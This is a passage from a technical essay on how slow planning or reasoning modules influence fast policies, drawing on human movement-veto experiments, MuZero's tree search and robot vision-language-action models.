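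No movements followed early red lights, apparently because participants had cancelled in time. To check whether the program had instead never detected anything so early, the researchers had it record its predictions without changing the light on 40% of trials in the last two stages. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before the movement.

Schultze-Kraft attributes the 200 ms mainly to the time needed to react to the light. A nerve signal takes only 25 to 30 ms to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, while stopping times in the stop-signal task are around 200 ms. On this reading, the point of no return depends on how quickly the person can veto the movement, as well as on the movement itself. A person who could react to the light in 150 ms would presumably have a later point of no return.

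### What the experiment leaves open

When participants didn't move after a red light, they might have cancelled a movement, or they might not have been preparing one. Schultze-Kraft looked for a second sign of preparation, a change in brain rhythms that usually accompanies movement. A program trained on this sign detected it before the red light with 58.9% accuracy in these trials, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 50.5% for the random red lights of the first stage. So some of these trials were probably real cancellations, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

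The 200 ms figure is also an average for ten people pressing a pedal. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 ms by Matsuhashi and Hallett, who interrupted people at random times. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* found a mean of about 250 ms in 12 people, with individual values from 80 to 670 ms. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same research group as the pedal experiment, adds that the limit probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed.

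It is also unclear what the participants were cancelling. Some researchers think that the early readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, and that the person commits to moving only when the fluctuations cross a threshold, about 200 ms before the movement. If so, someone who stopped before that point had not yet decided to move. The result would still show that an early readiness potential doesn't make the movement inevitable. But the result may not apply to more important decisions, since *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that deliberate choices lack the readiness potential Libet found for arbitrary ones.

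The experiment can't settle the dispute over Libet's veto either, because a red light told participants when to stop. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, note that researchers don't yet understand well how stopping on instruction differs from stopping by one's own decision. Still, the timing poses a problem for Libet, because by his figures people notice the urge to move 150 to 200 ms before they move, and a red light shown then would come too late to stop them. His veto could work only if a person's own decision to stop takes effect faster than a reaction to a light. That is possible, since people don't have to see and recognise their own decisions, but the experiment didn't test it.

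### Full authority, but too late

In the race model, the stop process always prevents the action if it finishes before the go process. Yet in the worked example, 81% of actions still occur when the stop signal comes after 300 ms. Giving the stop process more power over the muscles would not lower that share, but any change that gains time would. The share would fall to 50% if the signal came 70 ms earlier, stopping took 70 ms less, or the go process took 70 ms more.

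When people expect a stop signal, they often slow down and wait for it. Verbruggen and colleagues tell experimenters to discourage this because it makes stopping times harder to estimate. Outside the laboratory, waiting can be a sensible precaution, but it delays every action, including those that never needed to be stopped. Engineers have to allow for the same kind of delay when they calculate a car's braking distance or how early a safety filter must intervene.

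Speeding up the action leaves less time to cancel it. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns against letting a machine carry out critical actions as soon as it detects that a person is preparing to move. Suppose the machine acts 500 ms before the person would have moved their foot. If the person changes their mind 300 ms before the movement, they can still keep their foot still, but the machine acted 200 ms before they changed their mind.

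## MuZero: search on top of a learned policy

In board games, MuZero can finish its search before it has to move, whereas a person trying to cancel a movement often runs out of time. The search also determines every move, so the learned policy can influence the choice only by guiding the search.

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, was given the rules of chess and Go, so it could compute exactly which position each move led to. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts what follows from an action, so it can also plan in video games and simulated control tasks without being given their rules.

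### How the search decides what to examine

Hamrick and colleagues describe three learned functions that MuZero's search uses. The first turns the current observation into a compact internal state. The second predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an imagined action. The third produces the policy prior for a state and estimates the state's value.

The program then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts from the current situation and follows the tree of actions examined so far. At every state in the tree, it takes the action a with the highest score:

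score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value from earlier simulations that took action a, and P(a) is the action's prior. The search has tried a from this state n(a) times and has tried actions from this state N times in total, and c sets the weight of the bonus. When a simulation reaches an untried action, the program adds the resulting state to the tree, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update the average of every action on the path back to the start.

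The bonus is proportional to the prior. It shrinks when the search tries the action and slowly grows when it tries others. Hamrick and colleagues set c to about 1.25, with a slight rise in long searches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives essentially the same rule for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero.

When the simulations run out, the program counts how often it tried each action from the current situation. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that an AlphaZero-style program usually plays the most-tried action when it is being evaluated. During training, it samples an action with probabilities based on the counts. The estimated values therefore affect the choice only by changing how many simulations each action gets.

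Take an invented position with two possible moves, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win. The policy gives move A a probability of 99% and move B 1%, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.7. Suppose the first ten simulations all try A. Its score is then

0.5 + 1.25 × 0.99 × √10 / 11 ≈ 0.86.

If the search starts B at a value of 0, with no information about B yet, B's score is only 1.25 × 0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.04, and the eleventh simulation also goes to A.

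### How far search can move away from the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this rule achieves. They showed that the share of simulations each action receives approximates the distribution y that maximises

q · y − λ KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (|A| + N).

The term q · y is the expected value of an action drawn from y. KL(P, y) is the sum of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) over all actions, which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as the two diverge. |A| is the number of available actions. λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreeing with the policy, and it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of simulations N grows.

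Because the prior P comes first and y second, the penalty is very large if y gives almost no probability to an action the policy favours. The search can therefore lower that action's probability, but not to zero.

Grill and colleagues also give the solution:

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − q(a)).

The constant α lies just above the highest value and makes the shares add up to 1. Each action's share is proportional to its prior, and it rises steeply as the action's value approaches α. If the values in the example stay fixed at 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives these results:

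| Simulations | λ | Share for the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.17 | 19% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 78% |

The better move's share passes one half after about 150 simulations, and a program that plays the most-tried move would then switch to it. When the difference in value is large, a long enough search can therefore overrule a policy that gives a worse move 99% probability. If the better move were worth 0.52 instead of 0.7, its share would be only about 1.8% after 800 simulations, so the policy still determines the choice when the moves are close in value.

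The formula is less reliable for short searches, because a search can try a move only a whole number of times. Even with both values known from the start, the selection rule would not try B until the 23rd simulation. Grill and colleagues suggest using the formula directly instead of the counts. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, their version clearly beat MuZero with five simulations per action, and the two performed about equally well from 24 simulations upwards.

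### Why fixed values flatter the planner

The table assumes that B's value of 0.7 is available to the search from the start. In practice, the search has to try B to estimate its value, and B's low prior delays that first try. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) describe the standard algorithm as starting every untried move at a value of 0. With that starting value, the search would first try B after about 1,800 simulations, so B's share after 800 simulations would be zero instead of 78%.

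Even if A turned out to be a certain loss, the search would not try B until it had run about 100 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues used 50 simulations per action in five of their eight tasks, which would be too few to reach B in this example.

Leela reduces this problem by giving untried moves a separate starting value. If that value were 0.4 in the example, the search would first try B after about 220 simulations. During training, both Leela and MuZero also add random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position. If the noise raised B's prior to 5%, the search would first try B after about 100 simulations, even with a starting value of 0. The noise applies only to the first move of each imagined sequence, so it doesn't help the search find an unlikely reply deeper in the tree.

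Trying a move once may not reveal its value either. The first visit returns only the network's estimate, which can be poor for a move the policy rarely plays. If B is strong only because of a surprising follow-up, the search must also try that follow-up, and it again uses the policy's priors to decide whether to. Grill and colleagues add that even after the search finds a promising position, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect this.

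*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the standard rule can need an impractical number of simulations before it tries a low-prior move, and can therefore miss tactical traps. The paper's best new search method spreads out very narrow priors early in the search and limits how pessimistically it rates untried moves. With the same neural network, this method reached a rating of 508.9 ± 0.7 across games, against 508.1 ± 1.1 for the standard rule. The difference is within the margins of error, so fixing this weakness may not matter much in the average game.

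Frankston and Howard instead let the prior alone determine which moves the search examines. If a position receives 800 simulations, their method uses one on the position itself and divides the rest in proportion to the policy's probabilities. A move with a 1% prior therefore gets about eight simulations, where the standard rule might give it none. The method then applies Grill and colleagues' formula to the values it found, starting at the bottom of the tree. In the example, eight simulations might reveal B's advantage, and the formula would then give B its 78%.

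This method can't send extra simulations to a move that begins to look good, a disadvantage its designers acknowledge. But it is much faster: for one position in the board game Othello, 1,024 simulations took 8.9 milliseconds instead of 390. In Othello and two other games, networks trained with the new method matched those trained with standard search in about a third of the time. The planner can apparently improve on the policy even when the policy determines in advance how the search is divided, provided the planner can reweigh the results.

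*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) derives rules that give an action a larger bonus when its results vary widely, but still multiply the bonus by a function of the prior. These rules matched or outperformed the corresponding older ones on several benchmarks.

### Expert iteration

MuZero also trains its policy to predict how the search will divide its simulations, and the improved policy then guides the next search. This loop is called *expert iteration*, and it goes back to Anthony, Tian and Barber's paper *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Hamrick and colleagues note that earlier researchers had either trained a policy on a planner's results or used a policy to guide a planner, but had not combined the two.

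Grill and colleagues' formula helps explain when the policy can learn from the search. If λ is large, the search returns something close to the prior, and training the policy on that result hardly changes it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) likewise notes that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first preference can produce many positions but little new information about which moves to play. In Grill and colleagues' *Ms. Pacman* experiment with five simulations, most of the improvement came from giving the policy a better training target, while using the formula to choose actions added little.

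Training can also teach the policy which alternatives are reasonable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from a chess network trained to imitate the search's visit counts. These counts are spread over several moves when several are reasonable, and concentrated on one when the search strongly favors it. A network trained only on the best move in each position would lack this information. Because the paper's network plays without searching, the search affects it only through training.

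*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) points out that, in principle, a program can also do the reverse and add AlphaZero's search to policy and value networks that were trained without it. The planner would then have influence only at run time, whereas MuZero's planner normally has influence both during training and at run time.

### Switching off the search

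Hamrick and colleagues separated the two kinds of influence in eight tasks. Three required control of a simulated body: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah-like figure run and making a humanoid stand. Another three were the video games *Hero*, *Ms. Pacman* and a simplified version called Minipacman. The last two were Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and Go on a small board.

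MuZero can use search to produce training targets, to choose actions while it gathers experience, and to choose actions at test time. The simplest version in the study looked only one step ahead to produce its targets, took all its actions directly from the policy, and reached a median of 46.7% of full performance. The table shows the scores when the researchers added deeper search during training but still used none at test time. Scores run from 0 (an untrained policy) to 100 (the full program), and the tasks with the lowest scores without search at test time come first.

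| Task | Search for both targets and experience | Search for gathering experience only | Search for targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| *Ms. Pacman* | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| *Hero* | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
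| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

Using search during training either to produce targets or to gather experience added about 20 percentage points to the median, and using it for both added about 44. The two benefits therefore seem largely separate. Search produces better examples of what to do and also takes the program into more useful situations. In Sokoban, the program learned nothing when it used search only to gather experience, and in Acrobot it learned nothing when it used search only to produce targets.

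Adding search at test time raised the median from 90.3% to 100%. This is a fairly direct test of run-time influence, because both versions were trained the same way and differed only in how they chose actions afterwards. The gain was small for most tasks, and there was none in *Hero*.

Acrobot and Go were the exceptions. In Go, the program won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, when it used search at test time, but only 40% without it. In Acrobot, removing search lowered its score from 620 to 203. The drop in Go seems easy to explain, since an opponent can keep creating positions that the policy was not trained on. The drop in Acrobot is more puzzling, because Sokoban seems to need more foresight than Acrobot, yet the program solved 85% of its Sokoban puzzles without search and 97% with it.

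The search may have changed many actions with little effect on the score, but the study didn't report how often the search and the policy chose different actions. Search is also likely to add little at run time once it has successfully trained the policy, because the policy has learned to predict the search and there is often little left to correct.

### More search and unfamiliar situations

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether the search had been too short to matter by giving the fully trained programs up to 625 simulations per action in every task except Go. Scores rose slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban and fell in Minipacman, and the longer searches had no overall effect in the other tasks. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points below that of the normal program. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have accumulated.

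They then replaced the learned model with the game's actual simulator, which makes no such errors. The median gain over the normal program was still only about two percentage points. Scores in *Ms. Pacman* more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the program information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

To test whether planning helps most in unfamiliar situations, the researchers trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then moved them to new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what the programs could have reached by training on the new mazes. The search depended on the policy and the value estimates, neither of which had adapted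 to the new mazes.

MuZero's planner may not reliably take over when the policy meets something new. The planner relies on that policy, a value function and usually a model, which all come from the same training and may become less reliable together.

### Search without the policy's guidance

Hamrick and colleagues also tried *breadth-first search*, which ignores the prior and examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the program used the real simulator. Sokoban has only five actions, so five simulations were enough to try each one and choose the action with the highest estimated value. The program did much worse this way than when it just followed its policy.

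The researchers attribute this to the value function being least accurate for actions the policy rarely takes. The prior steers the standard search away from those actions, so it seldom encounters the errors. A search that treats all actions equally encounters them immediately and may choose an action because its value is badly overestimated.

The collapse doesn't show how much damage came from losing the prior alone, because the experiment also changed how the search used its value estimates. The breadth-first version kept the highest value it found along each path instead of the average, and it chose the action with the highest value instead of the one with the most simulations. Both changes make a search more vulnerable to overestimates. If five actions are equally good but their estimates contain random errors, a program that picks the highest estimate will pick the action with the largest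 upward error.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) ran a closer test in *What model does MuZero learn?* They kept the same type of tree search but gave every action an equal prior and replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. This unguided search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, but failed completely in a spacecraft-landing task and the video game *Breakout*.

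He et al. traced at least part of the problem to MuZero's model. They ranked action sequences by how likely the program was to take them and found that the model's prediction errors grew as the sequences became less likely. This makes sense because the model learns from the program's experience, which contains few of the actions the program avoids. In Cart Pole, they also confirmed that a search guided by the prior stayed closer to familiar actions and made smaller prediction errors than an unguided one.

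MuZero's planner clearly influenced its behavior at run time in this study. In all three tasks, the complete program performed substantially better than its policy alone throughout training. But without the value network, prior-guided search using the learned model improved only modestly on the policy in Cart Pole and the landing task, and did not beat it in *Breakout*. Search with the true model improved on the policy much more in those first two tasks, so errors in the learned model were limiting what the planner could achieve.

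The prior therefore both restricts MuZero's planner and protects it. Reducing the prior's weight would let the search consider more actions, but the model and value function would evaluate many of them inaccurately. He et al. found a similar problem when they used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same programs learned later, with large errors in Cart Pole and the landing task. Searching deeper won't reveal a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will lead to higher reward.

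## Robots: a slow vision-language model directing a fast controller

In MuZero the planner makes the final choice, but in most robots that combine a slow and a fast module, the fast module does. A large vision-language model interprets the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller controller turns the result into movement. The large model can affect the robot only through what it passes to the controller, and the controller may have learned to work without that input.

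### What the slow model passes on

Engineers divide the work this way because large models are slow. Cui, Ding and colleagues (2025) surveyed these designs in *OPENHELIX* and ran experiments on one of their own. They note that the largest version of RT-2, an early vision-language-action model (VLA) from Google, produced one to three outputs per second, while small controllers produce about 50.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes a current example, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. A vision-language model with about two billion parameters converts the camera images and the instruction into a list of vectors. The action expert then gradually refines random numbers into a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements. Half of its 32 layers use the vectors, and by default only every fourth layer can use those that represent words.

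GR00T's action expert has no camera input of its own, so the slow model has to run again whenever the controller needs a new view of the scene. In other designs, the controller receives camera images directly and can take many steps for each message from the slow model. In OpenHelix, built by Cui and colleagues, the message is a single vector. In RoboDual, it combines a representation of the task with a coarse version of the movement.

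In some robots, the slow model passes words to the controller instead. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed the ARC training method, had a separate vision-language model write a paragraph about the next step for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. In one run, the paragraph changed about once a second while the controller sent 15 commands a second.

| System | Slow model's input | What it passes on | Controller's own input |
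|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | Camera images, instruction | Vectors for images and words | No camera images |
| OpenHelix | One camera image, instruction | One vector | Colour and depth images, arm position |
| RoboDual | Camera images, instruction | Vectors for the task and a coarse action | Images, depth, touch, arm position |
| π0.5 with ARC | Two camera images, instruction | A paragraph of up to 900 characters | Camera images, arm position, instruction |

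Cui and colleagues don't count the original GR00T N1 as a true two-system design, because its fast controller has no camera input of its own. Disconnecting the slow model to measure its influence would also cut off the controller's visual information, so a failure wouldn't show that the robot needed a plan. An OpenHelix controller would still have camera input, so it could keep acting even if the slow model's message were outdated or useless.

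In all four designs, the slow model can redirect the controller only by sending it new input. It has no separate way to block a movement the controller has produced.

### When one call is enough

Cui and colleagues built OpenHelix from LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and a small controller called 3D Diffuser Actor. They tested it in CALVIN, a simulator that gives a robot arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before failing. They varied how often LLaVA ran, from every controller step to once every 60 steps. The controller never spent more than 60 steps on an instruction, so at the slowest setting LLaVA ran once per instruction and received no later images.

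The scores hardly differed, even when the researchers moved the objects during the task. The small controller could follow moving objects without the large model, succeeding in 46% to 84% of trials depending on the path.

To find out what the slow model was passing on, Cui and colleagues compared its output vector with the vectors for ordinary words while a block slid to the left. The closest words described the target object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction, with some noise. The output vector was always closer to "right" than to "left", whichever way the arm moved. They concluded that the slow model mostly summarised the instruction. That summary doesn't go out of date during the task, which would explain why refreshing it made no difference.

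Another experiment complicates this explanation. The robot's average fell from 3.45 completed instructions to 1.77 when the slow model received no images. A model that only restated the instruction shouldn't need them. The slow model may have used the first image to interpret the instruction without tracking later changes. Or LLaVA may produce poor vectors without the images it normally receives. The controller did much better with no slow model at all, averaging 3.27 in a larger test.

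Cui and colleagues then trained the slow model's output to predict the arm's movement as well, so that it had to contain visual information. They tested the result on 1,000 sequences with the usual instructions and again with more elaborate wording:

| System | Usual wording | Elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With slow model | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With movement prediction, slow model called every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
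| With movement prediction, slow model called once in 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The slow model raised the average number of completed instructions by less than 0.2 with the usual wording and by about 0.8 with elaborate wording. It therefore influenced the controller mainly by interpreting unfamiliar language, which it needed to do only once. These tests could not show much benefit from replanning, because each task was short and its goal stayed the same even when the objects moved.

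### Scenes that reveal the task

A slow model that mostly passes on the instruction has little influence on a controller that can infer the task from the scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a GR00T-style VLA trained on images alone with one trained on images and instructions. Across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time and the one trained with instructions 47.8%.

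Lian and colleagues blame the way people collect robot demonstrations. An operator usually performs one task many times in a fixed scene, so when a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". The policy learns by reproducing the demonstrated movements. If it can already predict the right movement from the image, attending to the instruction barely improves its predictions.

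Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a, the ideal policy is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

If the image determines the instruction, both probabilities in the fraction are close to 1, so the policy is nearly the same with or without the instruction. More generally, the information the instruction adds about the action, beyond what the image provides, is at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. That uncertainty is 1 bit if a scene's demonstrations are split evenly between two instructions, and about 0.08 bits if 99% have one instruction and the rest have the other.

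A second experiment, on simulated handling tasks from the LIBERO collection, shows how much this depends on the scenes. In three of the four sets below, each scene corresponds to a single task. In the Goal set, several tasks share the same bowls, stove and drawer.

| LIBERO set | Trained on images only | Trained on images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
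| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

These experiments show that images are enough for most of the tasks. But the image-only policy was a separate one that had never received instructions, so its success doesn't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The Goal result suggests otherwise, since ordinary training produced a policy that used language when the scene was ambiguous.

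Language also seems to help in unfamiliar surroundings. Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without language instructions on recordings of real robots, where their prediction errors were fairly similar (0.08 with instructions and 0.13 with images only). In a simulator that looked different, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while an ordinary VLA succeeded 55.2% of the time. LangForce raised this to 66.5% by training the policy to encode information about the instruction that the image alone doesn't provide.

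In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a finished policy more directly by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". Then they ran 100 cases with each kind of image and checked whether the predicted movement went in the instructed direction. Random guessing would get the direction right half the time.

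| Image given with the instruction | Movements in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The original image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Another image of the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The last result is the most informative. Deleting the image, like deleting a plan, might disrupt any movement, but an image from the opposite movement usually made the policy move against the stated direction. The test does not fully separate the effects of words and vision, because many instructions also mentioned a target. If the instruction was to move up to a target that was now below the gripper, the arm could not both move upward and approach it.

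To remedy this, Lin and colleagues cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained the policy on them without images, so it had to predict each movement from only the words and the arm's position. Combining this with ordinary pretraining raised average success by up to 17.8 percentage points in simulation and 45 points on real robots, compared with no pretraining. Training on the image-free examples alone also helped more than ordinary pretraining alone, which supports the idea that standard training doesn't teach policies enough about language.

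### Where instructions affect movement

Instructions have some effect inside current VLAs. Wulff and Cangelosi traced this effect in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of LIBERO's ten long tasks. They altered each instruction by substituting a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object absent from the scene, or deleting the text.

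They then used *activation patching*. They ran the model with the correct instruction and saved its internal activity, then ran it twice with the altered instruction, the second time replacing the activity at one layer with the saved version. If the replacement changed how closely the predicted movement matched the demonstration, that layer was carrying information from the instruction that affected the action.

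In GR00T, the effects were strongest in the first third of the action expert's layers and followed the spacing of the layers that draw on the slow model's output. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. Reversed directions and missing instructions had the largest effects, while synonyms had little effect. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym, which suggests the model identified the object mainly from the scene.

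The results for GR00T are more reliable than those for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi first scanned every layer with an approximation of patching that took less compute, then checked some layers by actual patching. The correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5.

This study measured prediction error on recorded movements, and the models never controlled a robot. The researchers compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when they had reversed the instruction. The results therefore show that changing the instruction changed the predicted movement, but not that a robot would have followed the new instruction.

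These results are also compatible with Lian and colleagues' findings. The recordings came from the Long set, where the image-only policy succeeded 86% of the time, so the tasks rarely required language. Wulff and Cangelosi also cite work by Grant and colleagues, who removed the instruction and found that restoring a VLA's visual activity alone recovered nearly identical behaviour. An instruction can affect the details of a movement even when the robot would complete the task without it.

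### Learning to write reasoning and reading it

If a vision-language-action model (VLA) performs better when it writes out its reasoning before acting, learning to write that reasoning may have improved its internal representation of the scene (training influence), or the action expert may be using the text (run-time influence).

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, separated these effects by training three policies on each of four benchmarks. The three policies share one basic design, in which a vision-language model feeds an action expert:

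- **No Reasoning** learns only to predict movements.
- **Explicit Reasoning** also learns to write reasoning, and its action expert reads the text before acting.
- **TacitVLA** learns to write the same reasoning, but its action expert can't read the text for the current movement.

Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA have the same training data and objective, and differ only in what the action expert can attend to. Comparing TacitVLA with No Reasoning measures the benefit of learning to write reasoning, and comparing it with Explicit Reasoning measures the benefit of letting the action expert read that reasoning.

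Earlier comparisons were less controlled. Lu and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' experiments also changed the mixture of training examples, and that other researchers switched off the text in a policy trained to rely on it.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.2% | 82.7% | 81.5% |
| RMBench, four memory tasks | 60.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
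| LIBERO | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |

LIBERO-Plus alters the standard LIBERO tasks, for example by moving the camera, changing the lighting or starting the arm in a new position. Learning to write reasoning added 5.3 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus, and reading it added another 0.6. The standard tasks left almost no room for improvement. TacitVLA wrote no text while acting on either benchmark, so the benefit of reasoning came entirely from training.

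The driving test used 441 simulated 20-second scenes. Learning to write explanations of driving decisions raised the scene score by 6.1 points, but reading them did not raise it further. This fits the small effect Manalu and colleagues found when they edited a driving model's text.

The policies differed more on other driving measures. Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of drives, compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning. It also drove 1.01 km between infractions, compared with 0.87 km for the other two. The difference in collisions between the two reasoning policies is about five scenes in 441 and may not replicate, but equal scene scores don't rule out a small safety benefit from reading the text.

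The gaps on LIBERO-Plus were also larger under some conditions than on average. With a moved camera, Explicit Reasoning scored 51.5% and TacitVLA 42.2%. With altered sensor input, TacitVLA led by 60.0% to 51.1%. Reading the text might help with a moved camera and hurt with altered sensor input, but the gaps may also come from chance differences between training runs. Even on one group of RoboMME tasks for which none of the policies wrote text, TacitVLA beat Explicit Reasoning by 37.8% to 27.7%.

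Lu and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times but compared only one trained policy of each kind in most tests. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large average benefit from reading the text, but it can't rule out a benefit of a few points.

### The cost of waiting for text

Explicit Reasoning had to finish writing before it could act, which made it much slower:

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning |
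|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 127 ms | 127 ms | 220 ms |
| RMBench | 162–170 ms | 169–171 ms | 236–294 ms |
| LIBERO | 147 ms | 147 ms | 495 ms |
| Simulated driving | 127 ms | 127 ms | 269 ms |

In LIBERO, the robot carries out five movements in 250 ms before it needs new ones. TacitVLA can choose the next movements in that time, but Explicit Reasoning can't. A real robot using Explicit Reasoning would have to pause or keep following old commands, though these timings don't show how such delays would affect success.

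In this experiment, the text gave the action expert no new information, because the vision-language model wrote it from the same images and instruction that the action expert could already use. Writing the text only provided extra computation, which the action expert apparently didn't need once training had improved the model's internal representations.

The result therefore doesn't apply to a planner that has information the controller lacks. It may not hold for more varied tasks either, since writing text helped Chen and colleagues' real robots, even though that text also came from the robots' own observations. Their tasks may have needed the extra computation.

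### Text kept as memory

Text can give the controller new information when it records something the robot can no longer see. In RMBench's Press Button task, the robot must press two buttons the number of times shown on the table and then press a third to confirm. The current images don't show how many presses it has already made. TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning therefore keep a *ledger*, a list of the subtasks they have written so far. Their action experts can read this list when choosing later movements.

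TacitVLA chooses a movement first and writes the next ledger entry while the arm carries it out. Its latency is

T(action) + max(0, T(writing) − T(movement)).

On the RoboMME counting tasks, choosing the movements takes 127 ms and carrying them out takes 800 ms. Writing the entry takes 93 ms and happens during the movements, so it causes no delay. If writing took 1,000 ms, the robot would have to wait an extra 200 ms.

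No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of Press Button episodes, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. Scores on the other three RMBench tasks differed by about a point, so Press Button accounts for nearly all of the 17-point gain in the RMBench average. When Lu and colleagues trained the policies only on RoboMME's counting tasks, TacitVLA reached 89.5%, Explicit Reasoning 86.7% and No Reasoning 79.0%.

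No Reasoning lacked both the ledger and the training on reasoning text, so these comparisons don't fully separate their effects. The ledger is the more likely cause on Press Button, because the count appears nowhere else and reasoning training made little difference on the other RMBench tasks. Deleting an entry and checking whether the robot pressed the button one extra time would test this directly.

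TacitVLA's final ledger matched the required count in 99.7% of Press Button episodes, yet the robot failed in about a quarter of them. In the failures, the ledger had the right number of entries, but the robot pressed the button the wrong number of times. Each entry names the subtask the robot is attempting and doesn't record whether it succeeded. So the planner can give the right next step and still fail to correct a controller that misses the button.

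### Traces designed to affect the action

Another way to address the weak effect of reading text is to make the text more useful for control. To stop policies from ignoring it, Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the usual plans, object lists and subtask names with traces that explain which change in the scene is needed next and how the robot should produce it.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 to label about 75,000 recorded demonstrations with traces that describe the scene and the robot's next step. They then trained π0.5 and Cosmos3-Nano, an NVIDIA model that predicts both actions and future images, to act on the traces. For the instruction "Put the marker in the pot", an early trace describes an open pot with the marker standing to its right. It includes the reason for the next step (the robot must pick up the marker before it can put it in the pot), directions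 to align the gripper for a stable grasp and avoid knocking the marker over, and a note that the task is unfinished.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues' first evidence that the controller uses the traces comes from attention, which shows how strongly one part of a network draws on another. π0.5's action expert attended mainly to the images when given conventional reasoning or subtasks, but it attended much more to the text when given ARC traces, especially to the parts linking the situation, the intended effect and the action. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the text changes what the robot does.

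They also gave the policies traces that conflicted with the demonstrated action. The predicted movements of π0.5, trained only on correct traces, changed little, so better explanations were not enough to make this policy depend on its text. Cosmos3-Nano, whose language component has 8 billion parameters compared with π0.5's 2 billion, produced clearly different actions. This is the most direct evidence that an ARC trace can affect an action.

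For π0.5, the researchers replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstration. If d is the distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements, they added a penalty proportional to

max(0, m − d)².

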